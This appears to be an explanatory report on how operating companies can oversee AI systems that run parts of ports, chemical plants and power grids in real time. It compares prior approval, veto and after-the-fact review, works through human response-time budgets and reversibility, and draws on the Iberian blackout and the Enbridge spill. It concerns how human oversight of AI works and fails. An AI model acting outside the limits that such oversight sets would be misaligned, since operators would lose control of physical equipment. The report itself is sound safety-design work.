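# Overseeing AI that makes real-time operational decisions in physical industries

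## What it means for AI to run part of a plant, grid or port

Chemical plants, power grids, ports and vehicle fleets run on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Much of this work has been automatic for decades. A controller holds a tank at its temperature, a relay opens a breaker when a line carries too much current, and a person in a control room watches the screens and steps in when something looks wrong. Newer software, which learned its behaviour from data or searches through thousands of options, now makes some of the choices that used to fall to that person. In most places it only recommends what to do, but in a few it controls the equipment directly.

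In this report, the control-room operator is the person who watches and runs the process. The operating company is the firm that runs the plant, grid, port or fleet and uses the AI system, and the supplier is the firm that builds or sells that system. The trade press uses "operator" for both the person and the firm, which can make it unclear which of them approved something.

A container ship running eight hours late affects a port's berths, cranes, crews, trucks and trains. The berth is empty in the morning, and two ships need it in the afternoon. The crane crew has come in with no ship to work on. Trucks are already on the road to collect containers that are still at sea, and a freight train will leave half empty unless someone finds it other cargo. Someone has to reschedule all of this, and each change affects the others. Arab News published the outline of this example from Bilal Abu-Ghazaleh,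 chief executive of 1001, a Gulf company that develops AI systems for ports, aviation, logistics and energy.

### The layers of control

Engineers divide the control of a site like this into smaller problems by place and by time, according to Control Global's *Plant-Wide Control Approach*. Each unit has its own local controllers, and fast layers of control sit beneath slower ones. Control becomes more centralised in the higher, slower layers.

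The usual way to describe the layers is ISA-95, a standard from the International Society of Automation that numbers them from 0 to 4. ISA presents the standard as suitable for logistics as well as manufacturing, so it covers the port too. The time scales in the table follow the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* reference page and, for business planning, Control Global. The port column is illustrative.

| Level | What happens there | Typical time scale | At the port |
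|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The physical process, plus the sensors that measure it and the actuators (valves, motors, breakers) that move it | Continuous | Crane hoists, position sensors, truck engines |
| 2 | Local controllers and the control-room screens | Fractions of a second, down to milliseconds | A controller damps the swing of a hanging container |
| 3 | Operations management: work scheduling, maintenance, quality, movement of stock | Seconds to days | Reassigning berths, cranes, crews, trucks and trains |
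| 4 | Business planning | Shifts to months | Shipping schedules and contracts |

The process industries divide the middle of this stack more finely. At the bottom, each regulatory controller holds one measured value, such as a pressure or a flow, at a target called its setpoint. Above these controllers, AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* places advanced process control, which handles all the variables of a processing unit together. A production control layer then coordinates the units, because running each unit at its own best point does not necessarily make the most money for the site. Higher layers act less often. In the scheme in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023), an economic optimiser picks new operating points every few hours or days. A supervisory controller steers the plant towards them, usually using a model of the process to calculate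 each move, and the regulatory layer carries out those moves within seconds.

AIChE stresses that each layer depends on the one below it. For oversight, the instructions each layer receives from the one above matter at least as much, because a lower layer can carry out a mistake without detecting it. A regulatory controller holds a bad setpoint as steadily as a good one. If the port's planning software sends two ships to the same berth, the cranes receive an ordinary work order with nothing to mark it as a mistake.

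### Where the AI sits

Learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data, can be used at several of these levels. In the mildest use, a model predicts when the ship will arrive, and people or other programs decide what to do. A learned model can also make the decision itself. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* describes models that supply setpoints in place of the economic optimiser, and others that replace the supervisory controller. The plants described below use reinforcement learning for this. The software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and uses a score for each result to learn which actions work best.

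Optimisers are older and need no learning. They search for the best combination of choices that satisfies a list of constraints, as the berth problem requires. Power grids have a close equivalent. *Transmission Topology Optimization*, from the US national laboratory INL, describes programs that take near-real-time data, work out which breakers to open or close to relieve an overloaded line, and inform the staff who run the grid. The laboratory rates the technology's readiness at 9 out of 9.

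Language-model agents are programs built around a large language model that can call other software and work through a task in several steps. So far they are mostly used at higher levels of an operation, closer to people, where the inputs are text, such as alarm lists, outage notices and planning questions. At the port, an agent might read the ship's message, start the optimiser and draft notices to the trucking firms.

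One reason engineers keep language models from directly controlling equipment is that the models' output can vary. Gerhard Koch, an executive at the equipment supplier Siemens Energy, wrote in POWER magazine that an algorithm that gives a slightly different answer each time may be fine for drafting a report but is a risk in a process plant. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, a slide deck from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, lists similar obstacles for grids: the grid follows physical laws, not probabilities; extreme events may lie outside the training data; and confidentiality agreements make much of the useful data unavailable. Variability is a bigger problem for language models than for reinforcement-learning controllers, which engineers can set to return the same output for the same input. The concern about extreme events applies to both.

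### Who acts, and when a person looks

These systems differ partly in who carries out the action. In advisory mode, the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out. At a port, for example, the software proposes a new berth plan, and the shift manager phones the crane crews and changes the truck bookings. In closed-loop mode, the system's decisions go to the equipment without a person acting on each one, so the software changes the bookings and issues the crane orders itself.

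The other question is when a person reviews the decision, and there are three common answers.

Prior approval means that nothing happens until a person agrees. For example, the shift manager reads the new plan and accepts it, and then either the manager or the software may carry it out. Published schemes are sometimes unclear about this category. National Law Review's *Five Steps Every Manufacturer and Supply Chain Manager Should Take* separates an "advisory" tier, in which people decide, from a "semi-autonomous" tier, in which people approve. In both tiers, a person must agree before anything happens. Presumably, the practical difference is that a click is enough to start the action in the semi-autonomous tier.

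A veto reverses the default, so the action goes ahead unless a person stops it. For example, the plan takes effect at 14:10 unless the shift manager has cancelled it by then. Silence counts as consent, so the plan takes effect whether the manager has checked and accepted it or is on the phone about something else.

In after-the-fact review, people examine decisions once the system has carried them out. For example, port software reassigns a berth immediately, and the manager reads the log at the end of the shift. By then the trucks have already driven, so the review can improve later decisions but cannot prevent harm from this one.

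An operating company can mix these forms within one system. The port might let software move truck bookings freely, give the manager a veto over crane assignments, and require approval before anyone sends a crew home. Abu-Ghazaleh told Arab News that the customer sets these limits, and that the platform logs every action and all of them can be reversed. The claim about logging and reversal deserves some suspicion because it comes from a supplier. Although a port can rebook a truck, it cannot call back a train that has left without its containers.

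Rail companies are considering the same choices. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, which Mussi, Metelli and colleagues wrote with staff from grid, rail and air-traffic organisations, describes two arrangements that rail companies are exploring for rescheduling trains after a disruption. In the highly automated arrangement, software detects the problem, picks a solution and executes it, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as delay thresholds and the priority of different trains. In the joint arrangement, people and software both propose changes and check each other's proposals. Joint working does not fit neatly into any of the three forms of review, because sometimes the person writes the plan and the software reviews it.

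### What is in use

The longest-running case of AI in direct control of a plant that its owners have described in detail is at Yokkaichi in Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which the supplier, Yokogawa, sponsored, gives the history. Most of the process was already automatic, but at one purification tower conventional controllers could not keep the liquid level steady while capturing as much waste heat as possible, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

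The two companies built a simulator from plant data and trained a reinforcement-learning model on it. Engineers examined the model's behaviour and sent it back for more training if they could not explain what it did or if the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months the system ran in advisory mode, in which control-room operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the settings they accepted into the control system. It then moved to closed-loop mode and ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced the system's formal adoption after about a year of operation, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C, and reported a 40% saving in steam compared with manual control. ENEOS Materials now reports more than four years of routine use.

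Those figures come from the firm that sells the system and the firm that bought it, and they compare the AI with people turning valves, not with a better conventional controller. Even so, a fault would be unlikely to stay hidden for four years in a continuous process. The record covers only two valves on one tower, inside rule-based limits, with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (devices that automatically block or stop an unsafe action) still active. Control-room operators can switch the AI off and go back to the conventional system, but this stops the whole AI system and doesn't let them review or veto single decisions.

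Yokogawa (2025) reported a larger successor at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated agents using the same algorithm directly control acid gas removal. This process uses a liquid called amine to strip corrosive and toxic gases out of raw natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator and introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the unit. It connected them to the plant's existing control system so that that system's safety functions would still apply. Early results were a 10% to 15% cut in amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use, and far fewer manual interventions. The detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa announced these results, so they are weaker evidence than the Yokkaichi record.

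Power grids offer a clear example of closed-loop mode. Generation and consumption must match at every moment, and when they differ, the Swiss transmission company has to buy and activate control energy, the reserve power that closes the gap. Swissgrid (2026) describes how the company first gave its control room an AI tool that recommended what to activate. Staff hardly used it, by the company's account mainly because using it took too much time rather than because its advice was bad. They also doubted that a machine could improve on decades of practice. The company brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Then, between January and May 2025, it turned the tool into an autopilot that selects and activates control energy automatically. Control-room operators now regularly check and categorise the results afterwards.

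Elsewhere in the grid business, AI mostly informs people:

- In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes learned models that forecast battery charge and large flexible loads, in five-minute steps for the next two hours. The company, which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, lists real-time decision support by language models only as a potential use. It calls adoption slow, partly because people find the models hard to interpret.
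- In California, the company that runs the grid has added language-model agents to its outage management system, where staff spent long hours reading outage information. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*, a trade-show session notice, presents this as a leap beyond chatbots and forecasting.
- EPRI (2026), a US electricity research institute, offers a language-model tool for testing that sorts control-room alarms by urgency and answers questions about them in plain English. Choi's laboratory has an alarm assistant of its own, which runs on local computers without a cloud connection.

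For much of the work, operators have little software even to advise them. Mussi and colleagues found that grid engineers have limited access to decision-support tools, and that they explore solutions by hand and then test them in simulation. Control rooms can take years to adopt a technology that is ready. In Britain, NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* calls the search for helpful changes to the network's layout "a wholly manual process", and in June 2025 the company began a study of whether software could do it. The American laboratory already considers optimisers fully mature for this task.

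### What companies have announced or planned

Remote operation differs from AI control because people can still make the decisions from a distance. Aker BP will run the three platforms of its Yggdrasil development, more than 150 kilometres off Norway, from a control room onshore in Stavanger. Two of the platforms will normally have no one aboard, but for now people onshore will make the decisions. Production should start in 2027. Koch, whose firm supplies the control systems, writes that Aker BP plans to use AI there for tasks ranging from spotting anomalies to scheduling, with a "one-button start-up" as the eventual aim. He calls fully autonomous operation a long-term vision.

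Suppliers are making AI control easier to buy, but they disagree about where it belongs. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announced a version of the company's main plant control system with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. Its competitor ABB is more cautious. According to Automation World's *ABB Launches Automation Extended to Modernize Legacy DCS*, ABB's new release keeps AI decision support in a separate digital environment, so customers can add it without touching the layer that controls the plant. An operating company that buys Yokogawa's kind of product will find it easier to move to closed-loop mode than one that buys ABB's.

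Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026) reproduces a 1 December release about language-model agents for process simulation and refinery planning. A user directs these agents, which work on plans and models rather than directly controlling equipment such as valves. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) covers a Beijing conference held from 1 to 3 December, which included a forum on whether industrial agents from different makers can work together and how to test their reliability. The forum is a sign of intent and some worry, but it is not evidence that Chinese factories have handed over control.

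### Companies that still require approval

Some operators are more cautious than those in the Japanese, Saudi and Swiss cases. In November 2026 the Finnish trade outlet ETN reported on a market survey by Advania, an IT services firm, of the data networks that connect industrial equipment. Advania's head of networking, Timo Lindfors, knew of no Finnish site where AI changes such a network without human approval. Customers first want to know what the AI proposes, why, and what could go wrong. They then make the change themselves or let the AI do it. Many critical sites also require a second expert to check changes made by a human expert. Lindfors expects companies to start with tasks where they can contain any damage, to require a plan in advance for undoing each change, and to loosen the limits as things go well.

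This is one supplier's knowledge of one small country, and it concerns network settings rather than temperatures or valve positions. A bad network change can still stop production, so the caution seems reasonable both to pioneers and to firms that follow them.

Broader surveys are loosely consistent with this. *AI manufacturing must start with workers* (Holmes, 2026) cites a 2025 Deloitte survey of 600 executives at large companies with US headquarters or operations, 29% of whom reported using AI or machine learning at the level of a facility or a network of facilities. That figure includes both forecasting models and systems that control operations. A more relevant 2026 PwC survey, cited by National Law Review, found that only 37% of operations leaders were comfortable letting AI agents execute a whole process. That result reflects attitudes rather than use, and some of the other 63% may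 already run closed-loop systems on smaller tasks.

### The practical problem

People struggle to review these decisions for the same reasons the decisions were automated. At Yokkaichi, someone had to make a judgement every quarter of an hour, day and night. Swissgrid's staff had all the data they needed but no time to analyse it, and the company says the real-time complexity "exceeds the human analysis capacity". A person without the time to make a decision rarely has the time to check it properly, if checking means going through the same data again. At the port, the optimiser can produce a new plan whenever a truck is late or a crane stops. If the shift manager must approve every plan, either the port waits while the manager reads or the manager starts approving plans without reading them. If nobody has to approve them, a bad plan can reach the cranes before anyone has seen it. Whoever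 sets up the oversight therefore has to choose which decisions a person reviews and find another way to guard against bad decisions among the rest.

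## Deciding which decisions a person has time to review

To set up oversight, the operating company first lists the decisions the AI system makes. An entry such as "berth planning" is too broad, because moving a truck booking by ten minutes and sending a crane crew home have different deadlines and consequences. For each entry, the company needs to know how long the decision can wait, how quickly a wrong choice would cause harm, and how long a person needs to check or correct it.

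If a decision can wait until a person has checked it, a person can approve it in advance. If a person can notice and correct a mistake before it does harm, they can review the decision afterwards. Otherwise, the company needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on a person, or it shouldn't let the AI make that decision.

### How long a person has, and how long a person needs

Process safety time is the time between a fault and the harm it causes if no person or automatic system intervenes. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, explains it using a measured value, such as a temperature, that leaves its normal range. The value first reaches an alarm point, where the control-room operator gets a warning. If it keeps going, it reaches a trip point, where an automatic system shuts the equipment down, and then an unsafe limit. The operator has only the time between the alarm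 and the trip to prevent a shutdown.

ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, breaks down the time needed when a person has to start a safety system. The equipment takes time to sense the fault and raise the alarm. The person then has to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it. After that, the plant takes time to reach a safe condition, because valves move slowly and hot vessels cool slowly.

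Suppose an AI system runs the cooling of a chemical reactor in closed-loop mode and, because of a faulty sensor reading, cuts the flow of cooling water. Engineers have calculated that the reactor's pressure will pass its safe limit 12 minutes later. The case and its numbers are invented, but the method is standard.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detect: the alarm sounds after 1 minute, and the control-room operator notices it 1 minute later | 2 |
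| Diagnose: find out that the cooling flow has dropped, and why | 5 |
| Decide: choose between restoring the flow and shutting down | 2 |
| Act: take control from the AI and open the valve | 1.5 |
| Equipment delay: the valve opens and the vessel starts to cool | 3 |
| **Total** | **13.5** |

The vessel passes its limit a minute and a half before the person's action takes effect, so the company can't count this person as a safeguard, however skilled or attentive they are. A total of 11.9 minutes would still be too long, because ONR expects a margin for errors in the estimates.

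The 12 minutes should come from engineering models of the process, and the 13.5 from task analysis, simulator runs or watching people do the work. ONR's guidance recommends including the time people spend finishing what they were doing, making sense of the situation and working through a large number of alarms. Diagnosis may take even longer when an AI system has caused the fault, because the control-room operator has to work out whether the AI has made a mistake or has responded to something real that they haven't noticed.

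A company can improve these numbers. It could raise an alarm when the AI changes the cooling flow instead of waiting for the temperature to climb. It could cap how far the AI may cut the flow in one step, so that the pressure takes 40 minutes to reach the limit instead of 12. It could also write an instruction for this alarm that shortens diagnosis and decision from seven minutes to three, which brings the total down to 9.5 minutes. But if the instruction always leads to the same action, an automatic trip could carry it out in seconds, and leaving it to a person would be hard to justify.

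A person who has no chance of correcting this decision in time may have plenty of time to approve or refuse it beforehand. If the only reason to cut the flow is to save energy, the change can probably wait an hour, and a person would need perhaps seven minutes to examine it. Prior approval stops working if the AI proposes a new flow every five minutes, because proposals would arrive faster than the person could examine them. It also works only if the person spots the faulty sensor, and people make mistakes even when they have enough time.

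### The minimum times that safety engineers use

Many companies set a minimum response time, below which they won't rely on a person. Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a consultancy's guide for process plants, gives 10 to 15 minutes as the typical minimum when someone can respond from the control room, for example by adjusting a controller or operating a remote valve. The reactor example fails this rule too, because only 8 minutes remain between the alarm and the last moment at which opening the valve would help. The consultancy adds that the person must be present whenever the fault could occur. A site may fail that condition if it isn't staffed around the clock, or if the same person is also unloading a tanker.

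Companies differ widely in how much they trust a response that meets the minimum. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards*, a 2013 conference presentation, reports that some give it no credit in their risk calculations, while others assume it makes the accident 100 times less likely. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, sets the threshold for stricter treatment at a factor of 10. Under its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims more than that has to treat the alarm and the person's response as part of a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a stricter engineering standard. HSE doesn't say how reliable a person is, and it warns that the methods for estimating this need expert users and are prone to error.

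These claims warrant caution. According to *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, a paper from the chemical engineers' institute AIChE, a disproportionate share of process safety incidents involved required actions that went wrong or came too late.

Nuclear regulators allow people more time. ONR expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, and it expects a plant's safety not to depend on human action during that period. The Western European regulators' association has a similar rule for reactors, but it counts from the fault itself, while ONR counts from when the control-room operator gets the warning. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which ONR quotes, suggests allowing at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions in the plant.

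ONR describes the 30 minutes as a design principle, and the figure doesn't come from measurements of how long people take. The principle assumes that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. The rule forces designers to build safety systems large enough to work alone for a while. If analysis shows that people need 40 minutes to diagnose a fault, the designers have to allow 40.

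An older handbook puts numbers on the same idea. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes a table of the chance that a control-room team fails to diagnose a single abnormal event in the time available:

| Time available for diagnosis | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
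| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

These are expert estimates, and according to the handbook, they could be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more. They also describe trained teams in nuclear control rooms, so a port manager distracted by a phone call may do worse. Still, the table helps explain why the limits fall where they do. In the reactor example, 6.5 minutes remain to notice, diagnose and decide, which would put the chance of failure above 1 in 10.

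The main objection to fixed minimums is that some responses are quick. ONR accepts this and gives the example of a crane driver. The driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, each is obvious, and the right action is always to stop. A company could reasonably count on such a driver to respond in much less than 30 minutes. The exception probably doesn't extend to someone in an office who supervises eight automated cranes on a screen, because that person isn't controlling the crane that fails and first has to work out which one it is.

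### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025 the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed, and roughly 50 million people lost electricity. AI played no part, but the case is useful because investigators have reconstructed it almost second by second, and people in control rooms had been working on the problem all morning.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of Europe's transmission companies, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give this sequence:

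| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 9:00 | Voltage on the Spanish grid starts to vary more than usual |
| 10:30 | The first significant voltage swings |
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swing back and forth; staff damp them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
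| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Another 1,655 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France opens, and the system collapses |

The collapse took less than 90 seconds. Many of the power plants had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. As these plants disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage, the voltage rose further, which caused more plants to disconnect.

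Spain had shunt reactors that could have helped. These large coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage. Staff had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pulling the voltage down, and had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E's panel found that manual switching took too long to connect the rest. The voltage began to rise only 57 seconds before the first large disconnection, and the two countries' grids began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe 22 seconds after that. Under any of the rules above, nobody should have relied on a person to act in that time.

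Human control was also slow in the hours before the collapse. After the oscillations, the Spanish grid company, Red Eléctrica, asked for more thermal power plants to help hold the voltage. The fastest needed about 90 minutes to warm up, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025), and a cut in the flow to Portugal could start no earlier than 12:45. The grid collapsed before either could help. The panel also found, according to pv magazine, that control-room staff could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what the generators were supplying. Part of the delay was therefore in detecting the problem, before anyone had a decision to make.

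The slowest link was to wind and solar plants. Citing the panel's full report, Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, reports that Red Eléctrica emailed these plants their reactive power instructions, which they took "a few days" to carry out. In Portugal, plants above 1 MW received targets from the grid company in real time, and none disconnected during the 78 seconds when Spanish plants were disconnecting. Morão takes this as evidence that real-time control works. The evidence is suggestive, but Portugal also kept its grid to a lower maximum voltage, and the trouble started in Spain. Portugal still lost power after so much Spanish generation had disconnected.

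One of the plants due to control voltage became unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica decided not to replace it because conditions looked adequate. That left 11 thermal plants to control voltage, the lowest number that year. The company had hours to make that decision, which probably deserved more careful review than anything its staff did after 12:32.

Automatic protection did not prevent the collapse either. Both countries' emergency schemes, which disconnect customers when generation falls short, activated as designed, but they were designed for falling frequency and this collapse came from rising voltage. Some power plants had protection settings that disconnected them too early or without delay, which sped up the collapse. An operating company that replaces a person with a faster device still has to check which failures the device covers and whether its settings are right.

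The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the grid synchronized, according to a passage quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. Power Magazine reports a recommendation to control shunt reactors automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a milder recommendation for a detailed analysis of such situations and a common European approach where appropriate. Red Eléctrica told Enlit that it "did not fail" and that it had already adopted or begun many of the recommendations.

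Data centres and other large computing loads are a newer source of fast change on North American grids. *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), a set of papers from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability there, contains a draft alert about these loads, due to be issued on 4 May 2026. Since 2022 NERC has analysed numerous events in which such loads disconnected unexpectedly, none of which planning studies had predicted. A data centre's own devices can disconnect it or move it to backup power within seconds of a voltage dip, without anyone in the grid's control room making a decision.

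Six of the draft alert's seven recommended actions are for preparation or later analysis, such as collecting better models, studying stability every year, testing new sites before they connect and installing fault recorders. Only one, a direct line of communication between control rooms and data centres, would help people during an event. The alert is not binding, but its emphasis makes sense because people can do most of their useful work before an event when a load can vanish in seconds.

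### Whether anyone can undo the action

A company also needs to know whether it can undo a wrong decision. If it can, letting the AI act first and reviewing the result later may do little harm. This is why claims like Abu-Ghazaleh's, that a platform logs every action and can reverse all of them, appeal to buyers.

Changes made in software can often be undone using the log. A planner can restore yesterday's schedule, for example. With physical equipment, someone can use the log to send the opposite command, but that may not bring back the earlier situation. Closing a valve doesn't separate two liquids that have already mixed, and cooling a vessel doesn't repair a weld that cracked when the AI heated the vessel too fast. At the port, software can change a berth back to the original in a second, but that doesn't bring back the crane crew that went home at noon.

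Time also limits which decisions people can reverse. Staff could switch the Spanish shunt reactors on and off, so every disconnection was reversible in principle, but at 12:32 nobody could reverse enough of them quickly enough to help. A company can take a power plant off the grid fairly quickly but may need 90 minutes or more to bring it back. After the blackout, parts of Spain waited up to 16 hours for power, and in several regions the first attempts to restart the grid failed.

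For oversight, an action counts as reversible only if the staff on shift can use the equipment they have to restore a safe physical state before the harm occurs. The time budget from the reactor example applies here too, where the action is now the reversal. A wrong truck booking easily meets this test if someone notices it an hour before the truck leaves, but not once the truck is on the motorway.

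Later decisions can make an earlier one harder to reverse. If the port software moves one ship at 14:00 and then plans ten more moves around it, putting the first ship back at 15:00 means redoing the other ten. The AI might do that quickly, but each change means new instructions for people and trucks already on the move. Reversing a decision can also bring back the problem it solved. The measures that calmed the Spanish oscillations pushed the voltage up, and a control-room operator who simply reversed them might have brought the oscillations back.

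A buyer can test a supplier's claim that a decision is reversible by asking for a demonstration on real or simulated equipment under a normal working load. Someone should make a deliberately bad change, wait as long as a person would realistically take to notice it, and then reverse it. The buyer should time the exercise until the equipment is back in a safe condition and record what the mistake cost. If the supplier can only show the log entry changing back, the test has shown that the software setting can be reversed, but not that the equipment can be returned to a safe condition.

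### Sorting the decisions

Once a company knows these times and whether a decision can be reversed, it can assign each decision a form of review. The table below does this for examples from this section and the previous one. The times are rough, and a real site would need its own.

| Decision | Can it wait for a person? | What happens if it is wrong? | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a train leave without its containers | Usually, for 15 minutes or more | Nobody can call the train back | Prior approval |
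| Take a power plant off standby for tomorrow | For hours | Bringing it back takes 90 minutes or longer | Prior approval |
| Cut the cooling of a reactor to save energy | For about an hour | Harm follows in 12 minutes, before a person can correct it | Prior approval, with automatic protection behind it |
| Move a ship due in six hours to another berth | For an hour or two | Changing it back is cheap until crews and trucks move | Veto, which ends before they move |
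| Shift a truck booking by ten minutes | Not worth the delay | Someone can rebook the truck | After-the-fact review |
| Activate reserve power to balance a grid | Barely | Later activations can correct a small error | After-the-fact review, within automatic limits |
| Respond to a fast voltage rise | No | The grid can collapse within 90 seconds | Automatic protection |
| Stop a crane when someone walks under the load | No | Injury within seconds | Automatic protection |

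Automatic protection is often combined with a form of review. In the reactor case, a person approves the change in advance because there is time, and an automatic trip shuts the reactor down if the approved change is dangerous.

A veto is the easiest assignment to get wrong. It works only if someone is watching during the notice period and the period is long enough for that person to examine the decision. If the software changes a ship's berth six hours before arrival, a one-hour veto is realistic. If it changes the berth twenty minutes before arrival, the shift manager may see the notice only after the cranes have moved, and can then only review the decision after the fact. The entry for "move a ship" should therefore have separate lines for early and late changes.

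Some decisions fit nowhere in the table because they can't wait, nobody can undo them, and no automatic device would catch a serious mistake. A company shouldn't give these decisions to an AI system. It should also closely examine how the site handles them today, since a control-room operator has no more time than a person reviewing the AI would.

Published schemes usually sort decisions differently. *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (Panigrahi, 2026) proposes three zones for AI agents in factories. The agent acts alone on low-risk actions that it has carried out successfully many times, such as reordering parts. It pauses for a quick confirmation when the risk or novelty is moderate. When either is high, a person reviews the action before the agent takes it. Panigrahi co-founded a company that sells software to manufacturers, and the article proposes this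 design but reports no trial of it.

The attention to novelty improves on a table like the one above. A truck booking is normally harmless, but a hundred changed bookings in five minutes may mean that a data feed has failed, and a person should probably look before the trucks move. Panigrahi also argues that the people who run the process should set the thresholds, with support from the supplier and the IT department. That seems right, because only they know the consequences of a false alarm or a missed fault on a particular line.

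But the scheme leaves out time and reversibility, so it can misroute a decision. Suppose a sensor reading suggests that a machine is overheating, and the agent wants to stop the production line. Stopping the line is expensive and unusual, so under the criteria of risk and novelty, the agent should escalate and wait for a person. But if the reading is correct, waiting is dangerous, and the agent or a simple trip should stop the line at once. People can then investigate while it is stopped.

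The "pause" zone has a similar gap, because Panigrahi doesn't say what the agent does if nobody confirms. If it goes ahead after a few minutes, the person only has a chance to veto the action. If it keeps waiting, the action needs the person's prior approval. The company has to choose between these for each decision, and the better choice is the one that leaves the equipment safe if the person never answers. For example, without an answer, the agent should stop an overheating machine but keep a train at the platform if it is still waiting for its containers.

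## Testing whether the person reviewing can catch errors

Prior approval and a veto both depend on a person recognising a bad decision, and people can fail to do that even with plenty of time. A company that relies on a reviewer as a safeguard needs to know how many errors that reviewer catches, just as it needs to know how often a valve sticks.

### Seventeen hours of alarms at Enbridge

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured in a wetland in Marshall, Michigan. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the official US accident report, puts the rupture at 5:58 p.m., in the last stages of a planned shutdown. Alarms sounded in Enbridge's control room in Edmonton, but the staff took more than 17 hours to learn of the leak.

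The staff attributed the low pressure to a harmless cause, column separation, which is a gap in the liquid inside a pipe. Michigan Public (2012) describes it as an air bubble that staff expected to clear by raising the pumping pressure. A leak calls for the opposite response. The staff restarted the line twice, and 81% of the 843,444 gallons that escaped came from those two restarts. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that 16 high-priority alarms sounded, and that staff were preparing another restart when an outside caller told them about the spill.

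People outside the control room had better evidence. Residents began reporting the smell to the local emergency line at 9:25 p.m., according to an NTSB document published by The Tyee (2012), but nobody called Enbridge's control room until 11:17 the next morning. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and by the time of the NTSB's report the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

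After a 1991 rupture spilled 1.7 million gallons in Minnesota, Enbridge made a rule that staff had 10 minutes to resolve this kind of problem before they had to shut the line down. The Tyee reports that in 2010 they pumped for over an hour, and that a manager who knew why the rule existed allowed another restart. The rule could have limited the spill even if nobody understood what was wrong, but people were able to set it aside.

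The staff overruled automatic alarms that were right, so they didn't trust the machine too much. They settled on an explanation early and fitted each new alarm into it. The NTSB chair said the staff failed to follow their own shutdown procedures "through three shifts", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB*, and the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB report* (2012) says the shift changes added to the confusion. A second reviewer is therefore a weak check if they start from the first reviewer's explanation. If an AI system had recommended more pumping that night, the staff would probably have approved it, because they had already reached the same conclusion.

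### Why people miss errors they have time to catch

**Falling vigilance.** *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic paper on supervising automated plants, draws on earlier experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour and still notice changes reliably. Requiring a regular written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In simulator studies for the US nuclear regulator, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues found that detecting a change was more mentally demanding than checking a value or operating a control (*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*).

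A company could change the reviewer every half hour, but each new reviewer might spend at least half the turn catching up. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

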